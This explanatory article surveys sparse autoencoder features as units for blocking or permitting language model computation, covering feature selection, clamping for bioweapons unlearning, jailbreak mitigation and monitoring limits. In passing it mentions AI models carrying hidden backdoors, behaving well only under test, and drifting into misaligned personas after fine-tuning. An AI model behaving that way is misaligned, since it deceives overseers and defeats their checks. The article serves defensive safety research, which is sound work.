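# Sparse autoencoder features as units for permitting or blocking model computation

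## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does it mean to permit or block one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active units. Researchers call these units features, and many respond to something a person can name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, security flaws in code, and dangerous content such as the production of biological weapons.

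If features have names, operators might also use them to control what the model computes. An operator could put the bioweapons feature on a blocklist, so that software suppresses only that feature. Or the operator could make an allowlist of the features a task needs and suppress the rest. Safety researchers have proposed both. Either list can work only as well as the features describe the model's computation.

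### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the transformer as a stack of layers that read from and add to one running vector per token, the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents that token alone. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers copy information from one token's stream to another's. The other layers, called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), process each token separately and contain the units people usually call "neurons".

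Early layers pass information to later ones through this stream, so it is a natural place for a checkpoint. Templeton and colleagues attached their SAEs to the residual stream halfway through the model because they expected to find abstract concepts at that depth. The stream is also smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute.

The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons that use it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues estimate that in a 50-layer model, the neurons before layer 25 outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, and so do the neurons after layer 25.

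### Why single neurons make poor units

A single neuron can be a poor unit to permit or block because it may respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Blocking that neuron to stop the model from processing Korean would also damage its handling of the other three. The axes of the residual stream are even less suitable because they are arbitrary. An engineer could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before.

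The leading explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this effect in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each network receives a list x of artificial concept strengths, compresses it into fewer dimensions (h = Wx), and is trained to reconstruct x from the result (x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five concepts, two dimensions, and every concept present most of the time, the network kept the two most important concepts on perpendicular axes and lost the other three. When the concepts were rare, it stored extra ones along directions that were no longer perpendicular. In a larger version with 20 concepts and five dimensions, the extra concepts first appeared in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A version without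 the ReLU never stored more concepts than it had dimensions.

Three concepts whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane show why rarity matters. If one concept is present at strength 1, it reads as 1 along its own direction and as −0.5 along each of the other two. ReLU removes both negative readings, so the network recovers the right answer. If two concepts are present together, each reads as only 0.5, because the other subtracts 0.5. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm when concepts rarely occur together. They warn that it is "very unclear" how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

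Superposition may not be the only reason neurons mix concepts. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still mixed concepts. They explain this with an example of a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common concepts that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split the probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two concepts, the model always splits the probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Ordinary training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

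So researchers began looking for meaning in directions in activation space instead of in single neurons, and they looked for more directions than the space has dimensions. An SAE can find such directions with little compute.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE takes an activation x and works in two steps. The encoder turns x into a long list of feature strengths, f. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from that list:

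f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

x = x̂ + e

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constant vectors b_enc and b_dec. The encoder computes each feature's strength by measuring how well x matches a pattern, adding an offset, and applying ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. Most features therefore have a strength of exactly zero on most tokens. Each feature also has a fixed direction in activation space, dᵢ, which is its column of W_dec. The rebuilt activation x̂ is b_dec plus the sum of each active feature's direction multiplied by its strength. The reconstruction error e is the difference x − x̂. The full set of features is called the SAE's dictionary.

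Training minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first part is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes the SAE towards using few features at a time. This penalty is multiplied by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise training could reduce it by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction. Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, and no one gives the SAE a list of concepts to find, dangerous or otherwise.

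The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two parts. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a larger error. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs across a range of settings and found a smooth trade-off with no obvious best point. They take this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts. The features available for a list of what is permitted or blocked therefore depend partly on a training setting.

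Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, the average number of features active on a token, known as L0, was below 300. For the largest dictionary, that is fewer than one feature in 100,000. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

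Features are named after training, when a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a description. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write the descriptions, then had a second model use each one to predict the feature's strength on further text. A description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual strength. The descriptions of the first five features in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. A description of that quality gives some indication of what a feature does, but it is a weak basis for a security rule.

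Some features do much better, such as one for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues studied in an SAE attached to the MLP neurons of their one-layer model. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. When they subtracted the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. When they forced the feature to its highest observed value while the model was continuing a plain count from 1 to 10, the effect on the output matched the label. A list of permitted or blocked features needs evidence of both what activates each feature and how it affects the output, since a feature that tracks a concept without influencing the output can't be used to control the model, though it might still be useful for detecting the concept.

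A feature can also miss some instances of its concept. Templeton and colleagues showed that strong firing usually meant the named concept was present, but they had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature fires whenever the concept appears. A blocklist depends on that reliability, because a feature that doesn't fire on some dangerous text blocks nothing there.

### The two lists as operations on features

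Suppose a safety team has put some of a dictionary's features on a blocklist and others on an allowlist. In a dictionary of millions of features, many will still be unclassified.

A blocklist sets the strengths of the blocked features to zero and keeps all the others. An allowlist keeps the strengths of the allowed features and sets all the others to zero. In both cases the software then rebuilds the activation from the edited strengths and hands it to the next layer. It also has to do something with the reconstruction error, which belongs to no feature. It can add e back in, or it can drop it. That makes four operations:

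- Blocklist, error kept: x′ = x minus the contributions fᵢdᵢ of all blocked features.
- Blocklist, error dropped: x′ = x̂ minus the contributions of all blocked features.
- Allowlist, error kept: x′ = b_dec plus the contributions of all allowed features, plus e.
- Allowlist, error dropped: x′ = b_dec plus the contributions of all allowed features.

For example, let the activation x be (3, 4, 2, 1) and the decoder bias b_dec be zero. An allowed feature accounts for the 3, a blocked feature for the 4, and a feature on neither list for the 2. No feature accounts for the 1, so the error is (0, 0, 0, 1).

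| Operation | Error kept | Error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | (3, 0, 2, 1) | (3, 0, 2, 0) |
| Allowlist | (3, 0, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |

Both lists pass the 3 and remove the 4. They differ only on the 2, the feature that nobody has classified. If the team had classified every feature, the two lists would have the same effect, so the choice between them matters only for unclassified features.

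The final 1 is a different sort of unclassified activity because it never appears as a feature. If the error is kept, it gets through under either list. This is consistent with a blocklist, which permits whatever it does not name. But an allowlist that keeps the error blocks every unfamiliar feature while permitting everything the dictionary could not describe. Dropping the error fixes this but makes the model worse at predicting text. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M, a small research model, with the SAE's reconstruction, without blocking any features. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

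The three features in the example sit on separate axes, but a real dictionary has more features than dimensions, so its directions must overlap. Subtracting one feature therefore also shifts the activation along the directions of features that overlap with it, including any on the allowlist.

### Flagging, clamping and stopping

Setting a feature to zero is only one possible response. There are three in common discussion, and they ask different things of the features.

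**Flag.** The software reads the feature strengths and raises an alert when something breaks the rule. It doesn't change the activation, so the model's output stays the same, and a person or another program has to decide how to respond. Bricken and colleagues list this kind of monitoring among the uses of a good set of features.

**Clamp.** The software forces a feature's strength to a chosen value while the model runs. Zero is the mildest choice for a blocked feature. A negative value pushes the activation in the opposite direction: clamping the blocked feature in the example to −4 gives (3, −4, 2, 1). A positive value forces a concept on, as in the Arabic script experiment. If cᵢ is the chosen value for feature i, the edited activation with the error kept is

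x′ = x + Σ (cᵢ − fᵢ) dᵢ

where the sum covers only the clamped features. Cunningham and colleagues used an edit of this form to study how a model works out who receives what in a sentence. They ran the model on one sentence, saved the strengths of its features, and wrote some of them into a run on a second sentence that differed in one name. Relatively few features were enough to move the model's predictions towards those for the first sentence.

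**Stop.** The software ends or withholds the response when a feature breaks the rule. Like flagging, this requires only reading the features, not editing the activation, but here every false alarm leaves a user without an answer.

Flagging and stopping both need a threshold, because weak firing is a poor guide to meaning. Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly for other San Francisco landmarks, and they expect very weak activity in general to mean little. With a threshold of 1, a blocklist monitor raises an alert on the example because the blocked feature has an activation of 4. If that feature had been inactive, the blocklist monitor would not have raised an alert, but an allowlist monitor still would have, because an unclassified feature has an activation of 2. An allowlist monitor can ignore the error e or treat a large e as a violation in itself.

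A mistaken clamp can also be harder to notice than a mistaken flag or a wrongly stopped answer, because the model may keep producing fluent text from the altered activation, with no sign that anything is missing.

### Default deny, least privilege and scoping

Computer security researchers debated whether to specify what is permitted or what is blocked long before language models existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), is a tutorial on how computers can restrict who uses stored information. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, sets out eight design principles. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, designers should "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Security engineers now usually call this default deny.

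In a large system, designers will fail to consider some objects properly. With an allowlist, such a mistake tends to refuse a legitimate request, which people notice quickly, whereas with a blocklist it tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. An unclassified feature is an object that nobody has considered properly, so this argument favours an allowlist.

Only part of this advantage carries over. In Saltzer and Schroeder's setting, a wrongly refused request is easy to notice. An allowlist that clamps deletes part of an activation without any visible refusal, and the model continues with what remains. An allowlist that flags or stops keeps more of the original advantage.

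Three more of the principles bear on feature lists:

- Least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. On this principle a model that answers questions about train timetables has no business using features for virology.
- Complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object. The residual stream is a good place for such a check, but an SAE at one layer sees only what the model has computed up to that layer. Later layers can compute more. Any error that the software adds back goes unchecked too.
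- Psychological acceptability: a user who has to translate protection needs into a very different specification language will make mistakes. A safety team thinks in terms such as "help with nerve agents". It would have to write its rules as feature numbers with approximate labels.

Since 2023, AI safety researchers have used the terms passive and active scoping for a similar pair of strategies. Passive scoping makes a model incapable of anything outside its intended task, and its proponents compare it to a whitelist. Active scoping removes a specified set of unwanted abilities, as a blacklist would. Most of the methods these researchers had in mind change the model itself by filtering its training data, compressing it or editing its weights. A feature list works while the model runs and can leave the weights untouched, but the motive is the same. Passive scoping appeals to people who worry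 about unforeseen failures, such as hidden backdoors or a model that behaves well only under test, because nobody can blacklist a failure they haven't foreseen. In *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, Hernandez explicitly invokes least privilege to argue that because developers cannot anticipate every attack or undesirable capability, they should specify what a system keeps and restrict everything else by default.

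Some interpretability researchers hoped to write out a complete list of a model's features, explain the model's computations in terms of that list, and so guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive people. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an "ambitious dream" and call it enumerative safety, a term they take from the toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues. It would require a dictionary with no reconstruction error and a correct description of every feature. All activity would then be classified, so it would not matter whether the operator wrote a blocklist or an allowlist.

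## How are features chosen for a blocklist?

To build a blocklist, a safety team has to find the relevant features among thousands or millions. *DECODE* (2026) reports that a dictionary typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features and calls manual inspection infeasible at that scale. Researchers use four methods to narrow the search. They search the features' labels, compare how often features fire on dangerous and on ordinary text, test pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted property, or clamp candidates one at a time and watch what the model does. Many studies combine two or more of these methods.

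### Searching the labels

The simplest way to choose features for a blocklist is to search their labels for words such as "pathogen" or "explosive". Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts feature labels for several open models. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), a study of removing bioweapons knowledge from a model, used labels from Neuronpedia. The study used the base version of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, partly because it had more labelled features available than the chat version.

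Language models write most feature labels. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a current pipeline. For each feature, it sorts documents into bins by the feature's peak activation in each document, with a separate bin for documents where the feature never fires. It samples ten documents across the bins, cuts each to a snippet around the token with the strongest activation, and highlights every token where the activation exceeds 10% of the feature's overall maximum. A language model reads the snippets and writes a description of at most 20 words. The model then guesses which bin each of 50 documents came from, and the description's score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true bins.

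A team that relies on labels will miss any dangerous feature whose label is vague or wrong. It may also find too many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that an accurate description of one feature can also fit many others, so a search for "virology" could return a dozen features with no indication of which ones matter for weapons. Another problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some cases because a more specific feature fires instead. Scoring each feature separately hides this because, according to *DECODE*, the general feature still looks sound when examined alone.

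### Why a good label score is weak evidence

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether label scores indicate anything about what a model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The random copies weren't trained on text, so their features can't reflect anything learned from it. As a control, they also fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding.

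Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features sampled from each SAE. The descriptions were scored mainly by "fuzzing", in which the language model is given text with some tokens marked and predicts, from the description alone, whether the marks fall where the feature fires. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance.

Features from random models can probably get good label scores because many features fire on a single word. Even a random network retains some information about which token it received, and a feature that fires on only one token is easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random models fired mostly on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens at later layers, a difference that label scores don't measure.

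Scores for trained and random models do not always overlap. Random models scored relatively low at the smallest sizes, and Bricken and colleagues had found that scores separated trained from random one-layer models. But a blocklist is meant for large models, where the gap was narrower. A feature that fires only on the word "anthrax" could also earn an excellent score, yet blocking it would have no effect when a user describes the bacterium without naming it.

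*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats a feature's label as a hypothesis to test on new examples, including hard negatives. For a bioweapons feature, a hard negative might be a passage on vaccine manufacture.

### Comparing dangerous and ordinary text

The second rule needs no labels, only two collections of text. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used bioweapons-related documents from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and ordinary articles from WikiText. Their procedure has three steps:

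1. Measure the share of tokens on which each feature fires in each collection.
2. Discard features that fire on more than a set share of the ordinary tokens, for example 1%.
3. Rank the rest by how often they fire on the dangerous text and keep the top N. They tried 10, 20 and 50.

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) also picks features by contrasting text to forget with text to retain.

The choice of ordinary text matters as much as the threshold. Biology is a small part of general text, so a feature for harmless biology can pass the second step and rank high in the third. *Don't Forget It!* used the benchmark's biology "retain" set for the comparison, with a threshold of 0.0001 on normalised frequencies.

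Farrell and colleagues closely studied one feature that fires on evolution, natural selection and mutation in the WMDP text, with a maximum strength of 10.88. On ordinary web text, it fires more weakly, up to 2.6, on adaptation, survival and advantages. The feature clearly belongs to the subject matter of the dangerous text, but it isn't specific to weapons, so blocking it means blocking part of evolutionary biology.

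Ranking by frequency also favours common concepts over dangerous ones. A feature for viruses in general will rank far above a feature for one technical step in making a pathogen more transmissible, which may fire on only a handful of tokens in the collection of dangerous text.

### Testing paired prompts

Paired prompts control for subject matter. The two prompts in each pair are as similar as possible, except that only one has the unwanted property. Features that respond to the shared subject fire on both prompts, so the comparison excludes them.

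*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) applies this to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Its method, CC-Delta, pairs a harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak "wrapper" of extra text. It averages each feature's strength over the tokens of the request, in both versions, and takes the difference:

Δᵢ = (mean of fᵢ on the plain request) − (mean of fᵢ on the same tokens inside the wrapper)

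Features that differ significantly across many pairs go on the blocklist. Leaving out the wrapper's own tokens keeps its subject matter from dominating the comparison. But the request has to appear word for word in both versions, so the method can't use jailbreaks that paraphrase or encode the request.

Pairs can also differ in ways the researcher didn't intend. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) reproduced CC-Delta's selection on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that the chosen features fired almost only on the first token of the plain request. They didn't fire on that token inside the wrapper, where it no longer came first, so the selection had picked up a difference in position. The features still helped against a jailbreak from outside the selection data, but calling them "jailbreak features" would misdescribe what they detect.

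OpenAI researchers have compared two models instead of two prompts. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an earlier procedure that starts with the features whose activity changes most after a problematic round of further training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applies this approach to GPT-4o, using a dictionary of 2 million features. After training on bad advice, the features whose activity rose most included several for misaligned personas, while those whose activity fell most included several for a helpful assistant. The researchers found causal links to behaviour in both groups. A blocklist could suppress the features that became more active, but it can't restore activity in those that became less active.

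### Clamping each candidate

The fourth rule tests how a feature affects the output. Clamping every feature on every test question would take too long. Farrell and colleagues had a dictionary of about 16,000 features and 172 questions that one of their models answered correctly regardless of option order, so testing every combination would have required roughly 2.75 million runs.

They therefore began with an estimate. For each multiple-choice question, let m be the model's score for the correct answer minus its average score for the wrong ones, and let g be the gradient of m with respect to the activation. The estimated contribution of feature i is

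aᵢ = fᵢ (g · dᵢ)

This estimates how much m would fall if the researchers set the feature to zero. For each question, they clamped each of the 20 features with the highest estimates to −20 and checked whether the answer changed. This required at most 3,440 runs.

They then tested the surviving features for side effects on unrelated multiple-choice questions and removed any that caused too many errors, usually setting the limit between 0 and 3 in 300. They also measured the damage to ordinary text prediction, because 3–5% of features did a lot of harm there without any benefit. These checks are necessary because some features chosen at random also changed the model's answer, but with large side effects.

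Farrell and colleagues found that, on one model, this approach caused slightly fewer side effects than comparing frequencies. They warn that it can overfit to the questions used, and they say the best selection method is still unclear. Testing features one at a time can also miss two features that carry the same knowledge. Clamping either one alone may not change the answer, so the team would leave both off the blocklist.

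### Features that detect and features that act

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder's side of a feature as detecting and the decoder's side as generating. Labels and firing frequencies cover only the encoder's side. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two sides separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*.

For each feature, they project its direction onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's top-firing tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction and compute

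P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in P caused by amplifying the feature.

One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

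Few features scored high on both measures. In a sample of 100 features per layer from two Gemma-2 models, input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third. Both were low in the layers between. This complicates choosing features for a blocklist, since Templeton and colleagues expected to find abstract concepts in the middle layers.

Selecting features by output score improved steering, which means using features to push a model's text towards a concept. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. These are gains of about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold over their own unfiltered runs. They report a two- to threefold gain because they compare their results with the lower SAE scores that AxBench originally reported.

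Researchers have since proposed other filters. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, which worked better than the output score on all three models tested. *From Input to Output* (2026) combines evidence about what triggers a feature and what effects it has, and also reports selecting features better than the output score alone.

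All of this concerns making a concept appear, whereas a blocklist has to suppress concepts. A feature with a low output score may still be worth clamping. Farrell and colleagues changed a model's answers by clamping features at layer 3 of 26, where output scores are close to zero. Those features presumably act through later layers.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) estimates how many features directly predict output tokens, using the weights of the model and the SAE without any text. It takes the ten tokens that each feature most promotes and tests whether their spellings are similar, whether their embeddings are similar, and whether the feature's effect is concentrated on few tokens. Averaged over layers, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B pass all three tests.

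The figure of about a quarter depends heavily on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each one at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so each test passes half the features at that layer. Three unrelated tests would together pass one feature in eight there, while three identical tests would pass half. The share also varies with depth and model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rises from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last.

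The distinction itself is better supported. Liu and Deng found that in 88–100% of pairs, setting a passing feature to zero changed the associated token's score more than zeroing a matched feature that had failed. Other features affect which tokens the next layer attends to, and zeroing them disrupted attention far more than zeroing matched features did. Such a feature may matter to a dangerous computation without favouring any recognisable word, so a team that searches labels could easily overlook it.

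### Building a catalogue of safety features

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the largest effort to label features specifically for safety, combines several of these rules. It labels features in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and covers pornography, politics, violence and terrorism.

They first had to decide which SAE's features to label. They built 10,000 pairs of queries, each with an original and a language model's rewrite that leaves out the unsafe concept. For each SAE, they counted the features that fired on the original but not on the rewrite in more than a quarter of the pairs. This count takes little work because it requires no labels. They then labelled features from the candidate SAEs to check whether the count had predicted how many safety features they would find.

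| Activation rebuilt | Active features per token | Mean squared error | Features passing the pair test | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| MLP output | 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| MLP output | 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 0.0858 | 120 | 505 |

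The SAE with 200 active features on the MLP output ranked first on both measures. The SAE with the smallest reconstruction error had no usable safety features. A team that chooses an SAE for its low reconstruction error may therefore end up with worse features for its blocklist.

Weng and colleagues use two thresholds to choose which features to label. More than 75% of the queries on which a feature fires must contain the concept (precision), and the feature must fire on more than 20% of the queries that contain the concept (recall). For example, suppose 1,000 unsafe queries are each paired with a rewrite that removes the concept, and a feature fires on 240 of the originals and 60 of the rewrites. Its precision is 0.80 and its recall is 0.24, so it passes, even though it does not fire on 760 unsafe queries. The researchers accept low recall because they expect each feature to cover only part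 of a broad concept, so a blocklist would need many such features together.

The two versions in a pair also differ less clearly than the method assumes. In one example, the rewrite changes a stabbing to a "physical altercation" but keeps the hostage-taking, so both versions describe violence.

The finished catalogue has 1,758 labelled features. DeepSeek-R1 wrote better labels than two other language models. The average correlation between predicted and actual firing was 0.33 for its labels, 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 0.19 for QwQ-32B's. To save money on scoring, the researchers split each query into segments and had a language model predict only whether the feature fires in each one. This cut the number of generated tokens by about 55%, and the scores correlated at 0.8 with those from the token-by-token method. The researchers don't report the total cost.

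As a further check, people labelled the activations of 200 randomly chosen features token by token, and Weng and colleagues compared the automatic scores with scores based on these labels. This comparison tests the scoring method but not how the features affect the output, which the researchers examined in detail for only two features. Amplifying a pornography feature raised the rate of unsafe responses from 22% to 74%, and amplifying a profanity feature raised it from 0% to 98%. General knowledge scores fell in both cases. These results are good signs that the two labels describe real effects, but the researchers say they have not validated the wider catalogue in this way.

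### A blocklist in a product

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has used a feature blocklist in Ember, a commercial service that let customers steer a language model by adjusting its features. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath says that before releasing Ember, the company removed features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features. McGrath doesn't explain how Goodfire identified these features or how many it removed.

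This blocklist limits which features customers can adjust. A customer can't turn a removed feature up or down, but the feature can still fire whenever the model reads or writes something relevant. To limit what the model itself produces, Goodfire separately filtered the model's input and output text.

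## What happens to a model when blocked features are clamped?

Researchers who test a blocklist measure how much of the unwanted knowledge or behaviour disappears and how much else the model loses. Early results were discouraging because the side effects were large. Later researchers did better by clamping less often, spreading a smaller change over more features, or restraining the features during training.

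### Zero and negative clamping

Farrell and colleagues ran an early test on gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, using the biology questions from WMDP. The model answered 44% of the 1,273 four-option questions correctly. Guessing would score about 25%, so they used only the 172 questions the model got right in every ordering of the options.

The researchers' most detailed experiment used feature 9163, the evolution feature described in the previous section, at layer 9 of 18. One question was why it matters that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct answer, option A, is that human activity exerts selective pressure. The feature fires mainly on the words of that option. They clamped the feature to lower and lower values wherever it fired.

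| Feature clamped to | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Option A keeps a probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | Almost no change |
| −10 to −15 | A starts to lose probability to C, a wrong answer |
| −18 to −20 | C has a probability above 0.99 |
| Below −20, down to −200 | The answer stays the same, while the damage to ordinary text prediction grows by several orders of magnitude from a tiny starting point |

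Clamping the feature to values as low as −30 did not lower the model's score on unrelated questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. Farrell and colleagues also tried multiplying the feature's strength by a negative number instead of fixing it at a negative value. This removed a similar amount of knowledge but caused more side effects, especially with several features at once.

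Clamping feature 9163 to zero may have had no effect because the same information was also present in other features, in the activations of tokens where feature 9163 didn't fire, or in the reconstruction error if the software adds it back. The model would then still have enough information to answer the question without that feature's contribution.

The size of the edit also matters. Even at the feature's maximum strength of 10.88, setting it to zero moves the activation only 10.88 units along the feature's direction, while clamping it to −20 moves the activation 30.88 units. The difference is proportionally larger when the feature fires weakly. At a strength of 1, setting it to zero moves the activation 1 unit and clamping it to −20 moves it 21.

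A negative clamp does more than remove a feature. Feature strengths are never negative on real text, so a clamp to −20 adds a new signal to the activation, and the later layers respond to it. In the bat example, the model became almost certain of a wrong answer rather than unsure. When the researchers reordered the options, the clamp led to a wrong answer in 19 of the 24 possible orderings, compared with about 18 for random guessing. For other features and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24, so some clamps removed an answer only when the options came in some orders.

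Farrell and colleagues then tested whether the direction of the push matters. They still used the biology features to detect when to intervene, but pushed the activation along the directions of randomly chosen features. On the newer gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less knowledge and did more harm to text prediction. On the older gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as those of the biology features. The biology features in the older model may have served mainly to detect biology text, and any large disturbance may have been enough to spoil the answer. A safety team could still use such a clamp to block answers, but it couldn't claim to have found and removed the knowledge behind them.

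### The comparison with retraining

The main rival method at the time was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's weights. It trains three layers with a two-part loss that pushes the activations on dangerous text away from their normal values and keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

Farrell and colleagues compared RMU on gemma-2-2b-it with clamping 10, 20 or 50 SAE features at layer 3. Both methods could reduce the WMDP score by similar amounts. Clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, although it appeared to do less harm to ordinary text prediction. Clamping 10 features harmed text prediction less than clamping 20 or 50. The researchers concluded that either the SAEs or the intervention method would have to change a great deal before clamping could be competitive with RMU.

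Clamping leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the clamp. A blocklist therefore works only when users reach the model through a company's servers.

### Clamping only when the text calls for it

Farrell and colleagues clamped a feature on every token where it fired, however weakly, so harmless text could trigger the clamp. Two studies in 2025 kept the negative clamp but changed the rule for when to apply it.

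*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* tests two rules on the base version of Gemma-2-2B. The first, Clamp Prime, clamps a blocked feature only when its strength exceeds a threshold slightly above zero. The paper's stated reason is that the features were rarely at exactly zero, which is surprising for a sparse autoencoder. Under the second rule, Refusal Clamp, if any of the ten blocked features rises above 0.05, the software leaves all ten unchanged and clamps one other feature, whose label concerns refusal, to −500.

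To rank the methods, the study combines forgetting and retention in one score. It first calculates how much of the model's accuracy above guessing survives:

R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25)

R has a maximum of 1. The combined score, called alignment in the study, is R on the MMLU questions multiplied by 1 − R on the WMDP questions. A model that loses all of its dangerous knowledge and no other knowledge scores 1.

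| Method | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp has the highest combined score, but it leads RMU by only 0.016. It brings answers to the dangerous questions closer to guessing but loses 3.6 points of general knowledge, while RMU loses none. Each row is the best result from a search over settings. The comparison slightly favours clamping because the study chose the clamped features by contrasting dangerous biology with safe biology, but gave RMU general Wikipedia text as its example of what to keep. RMU may therefore have treated all biology as dangerous. The two methods appear to have performed about equally well, which is still better for clamping than the 2024 result.

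The name "Refusal Clamp" is misleading, because clamping a refusal feature to a strongly negative value should make a model less likely to refuse, if the feature is labeled correctly. In a small adversarial test, both the clamped model and the RMU model produced gibberish, so the low WMDP score may come from disrupted computation, as with the random directions on gemma-2b-it. Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't show whether a model lacks the answer or can no longer process the question.

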